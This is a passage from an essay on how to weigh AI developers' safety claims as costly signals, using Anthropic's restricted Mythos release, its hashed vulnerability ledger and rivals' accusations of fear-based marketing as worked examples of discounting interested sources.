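Claims are easy to make, so people often look at what a company is willing to give up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if they back down or break their word. It describes four kinds. A company can bind itself with a public commitment to test its models. It can spend money at the start that it can't recover, for example by building a testing facility. It can take on ongoing costs, such as continuing checks on its systems. Or it can pay up front for something that may later earn the money back, such as research into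 making models easier to interpret.

But a costly signal is informative only if a sincere company would send it and an insincere one wouldn't. Suppose withholding a model costs a developer $100 million in sales. A developer that believes the model is dangerous expects withholding it to prevent $150 million in lawsuits and other damage, so it expects to come out $50 million ahead. One that privately thinks the model is harmless expects only to lose the $100 million, so it sells the model. Withholding the model is then good evidence that the developer believes it is dangerous.

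Now suppose that calling the model too dangerous to sell also brings publicity worth $120 million. The sincere developer gains $170 million by withholding it, but the insincere one now gains $20 million. Both withhold the model, so outsiders learn nothing about what either believes.

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos lies somewhere between these cases. Anthropic gave the organisations with access $100 million in model credits and donated $4 million to open-source security, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The donation was plainly a cost, but the credits cost Anthropic only the computing power behind them and let some of the world's largest companies try the product. Anthropic also priced Mythos at about five times its public Opus model. flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026),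 a hostile brief for company boards, objected that buyers could not verify the capability they were paying for.

The sacrifice was also short. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* points out that Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public two months after declaring Mythos too dangerous. The delay is consistent with building safeguards, but also with building anticipation. The article still argues that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety reasons, and that its safety policies are also good for business. For example, Anthropic said it needed to keep users' data for 30 days to prevent misuse, and the same data would be valuable if the company ever changed its promise not to train on it.

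If Stratechery is right, even a perfect signal of sincerity would show only that Anthropic believes its model is dangerous. A company can hold that belief partly because it is convenient, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning allows. Restricting access also becomes a weaker signal of sincerity as more companies do it. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) describes how leading developers increasingly restrict access to their most capable models. Once customers expect this of any leading model, a developer may restrict its own to avoid looking second-rate.

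Sceptics can send costly signals too. An open-model company that thinks uplift is negligible could accept liability for misuse, which should cost it little if it is right. Refusing would be weaker evidence of what the company believes, because even a harmless model can attract expensive lawsuits.

### When readers can check for themselves

The discount applies to claims the reader has to take on an expert's word. If the reader can examine the data and methods, the expert's motives have no bearing on whether the data support the claim, and citing them as a reason to reject it would be the genetic fallacy. Anyone can add up the ransomware attacks in the MIT paper's table and see that the 80 percent figure is meaningless, without knowing who sat on an advisory board.

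*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the kind of advice that Crawford and Sobel studied with disclosure that others can verify, where people can withhold information but can't lie. In that second setting, readers should be suspicious of silence. A developer whose model raises few false alarms has good reason to publish the rate, so readers can suspect that a developer that doesn't publish its rate has a high one. This inference is weaker when the developer has another reason not to publish, such as an information hazard.

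Secrecy doesn't always prevent checking. Anthropic publishes a ledger of software flaws that its models have found, including unfixed ones. For each flaw, it first posts a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula produces from the full description. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can run the formula on it and confirm that Anthropic didn't write or alter it after posting the hash. In an early version of the ledger, Anthropic reported that maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws and that 88 of those had public security records.

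The ledger doesn't prove that any flaw was real, because a mistaken description produces a hash just as a correct one does. Anthropic dates each entry from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. The ledger also doesn't show how many reported flaws were false alarms. Far fewer flaws have been fixed than found, which Anthropic attributes to the human effort needed to verify and repair each one. A critic could suspect that many of the rest were never serious, and the hashes alone can't show whether that is true. Biosecurity researchers could hash a list of dangerous steps in the same way, so that a reviewer allowed to read it could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

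Some discount should remain even when all the data are public, because readers can't check the studies that a funder chose not to pay for. Few readers have the time or skill to check a laboratory trial, so they rely on someone who does. The most useful checker is an opponent who has access to the data and strongly wants to find a mistake, because an opponent who reports finding none is speaking against their own interest.

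### The same discount for accusers

An accusation of bias can also come from an interested source. Sam Altman was running OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, when he accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, as reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent some of its investors a note after the Mythos announcement, arguing that it had an advantage over Anthropic in computing power.

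Suppose a reader thought there was a 50 percent chance that Anthropic had exaggerated. An accusation from a disinterested critic with the same accuracy as before would raise that to 90 percent. If the critic were instead a rival who, two times in three, would make the accusation whether or not it was true, the chance would rise only to 58 percent. Altman's interest doesn't clear Anthropic of exaggerating, just as Anthropic's interest doesn't show that Mythos was harmless.

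The same applies to David Sacks, whose former business was investing in start-ups, and to virologists' critics who were advising on a bill to restrict virology. It also applies to 1a3orn, who opposed limits on open models, but much less to 1a3orn's audit, because anyone can check its citations. Readers have to rely much less on an accuser's word when the accuser publishes the evidence than when the accuser offers only a motive.
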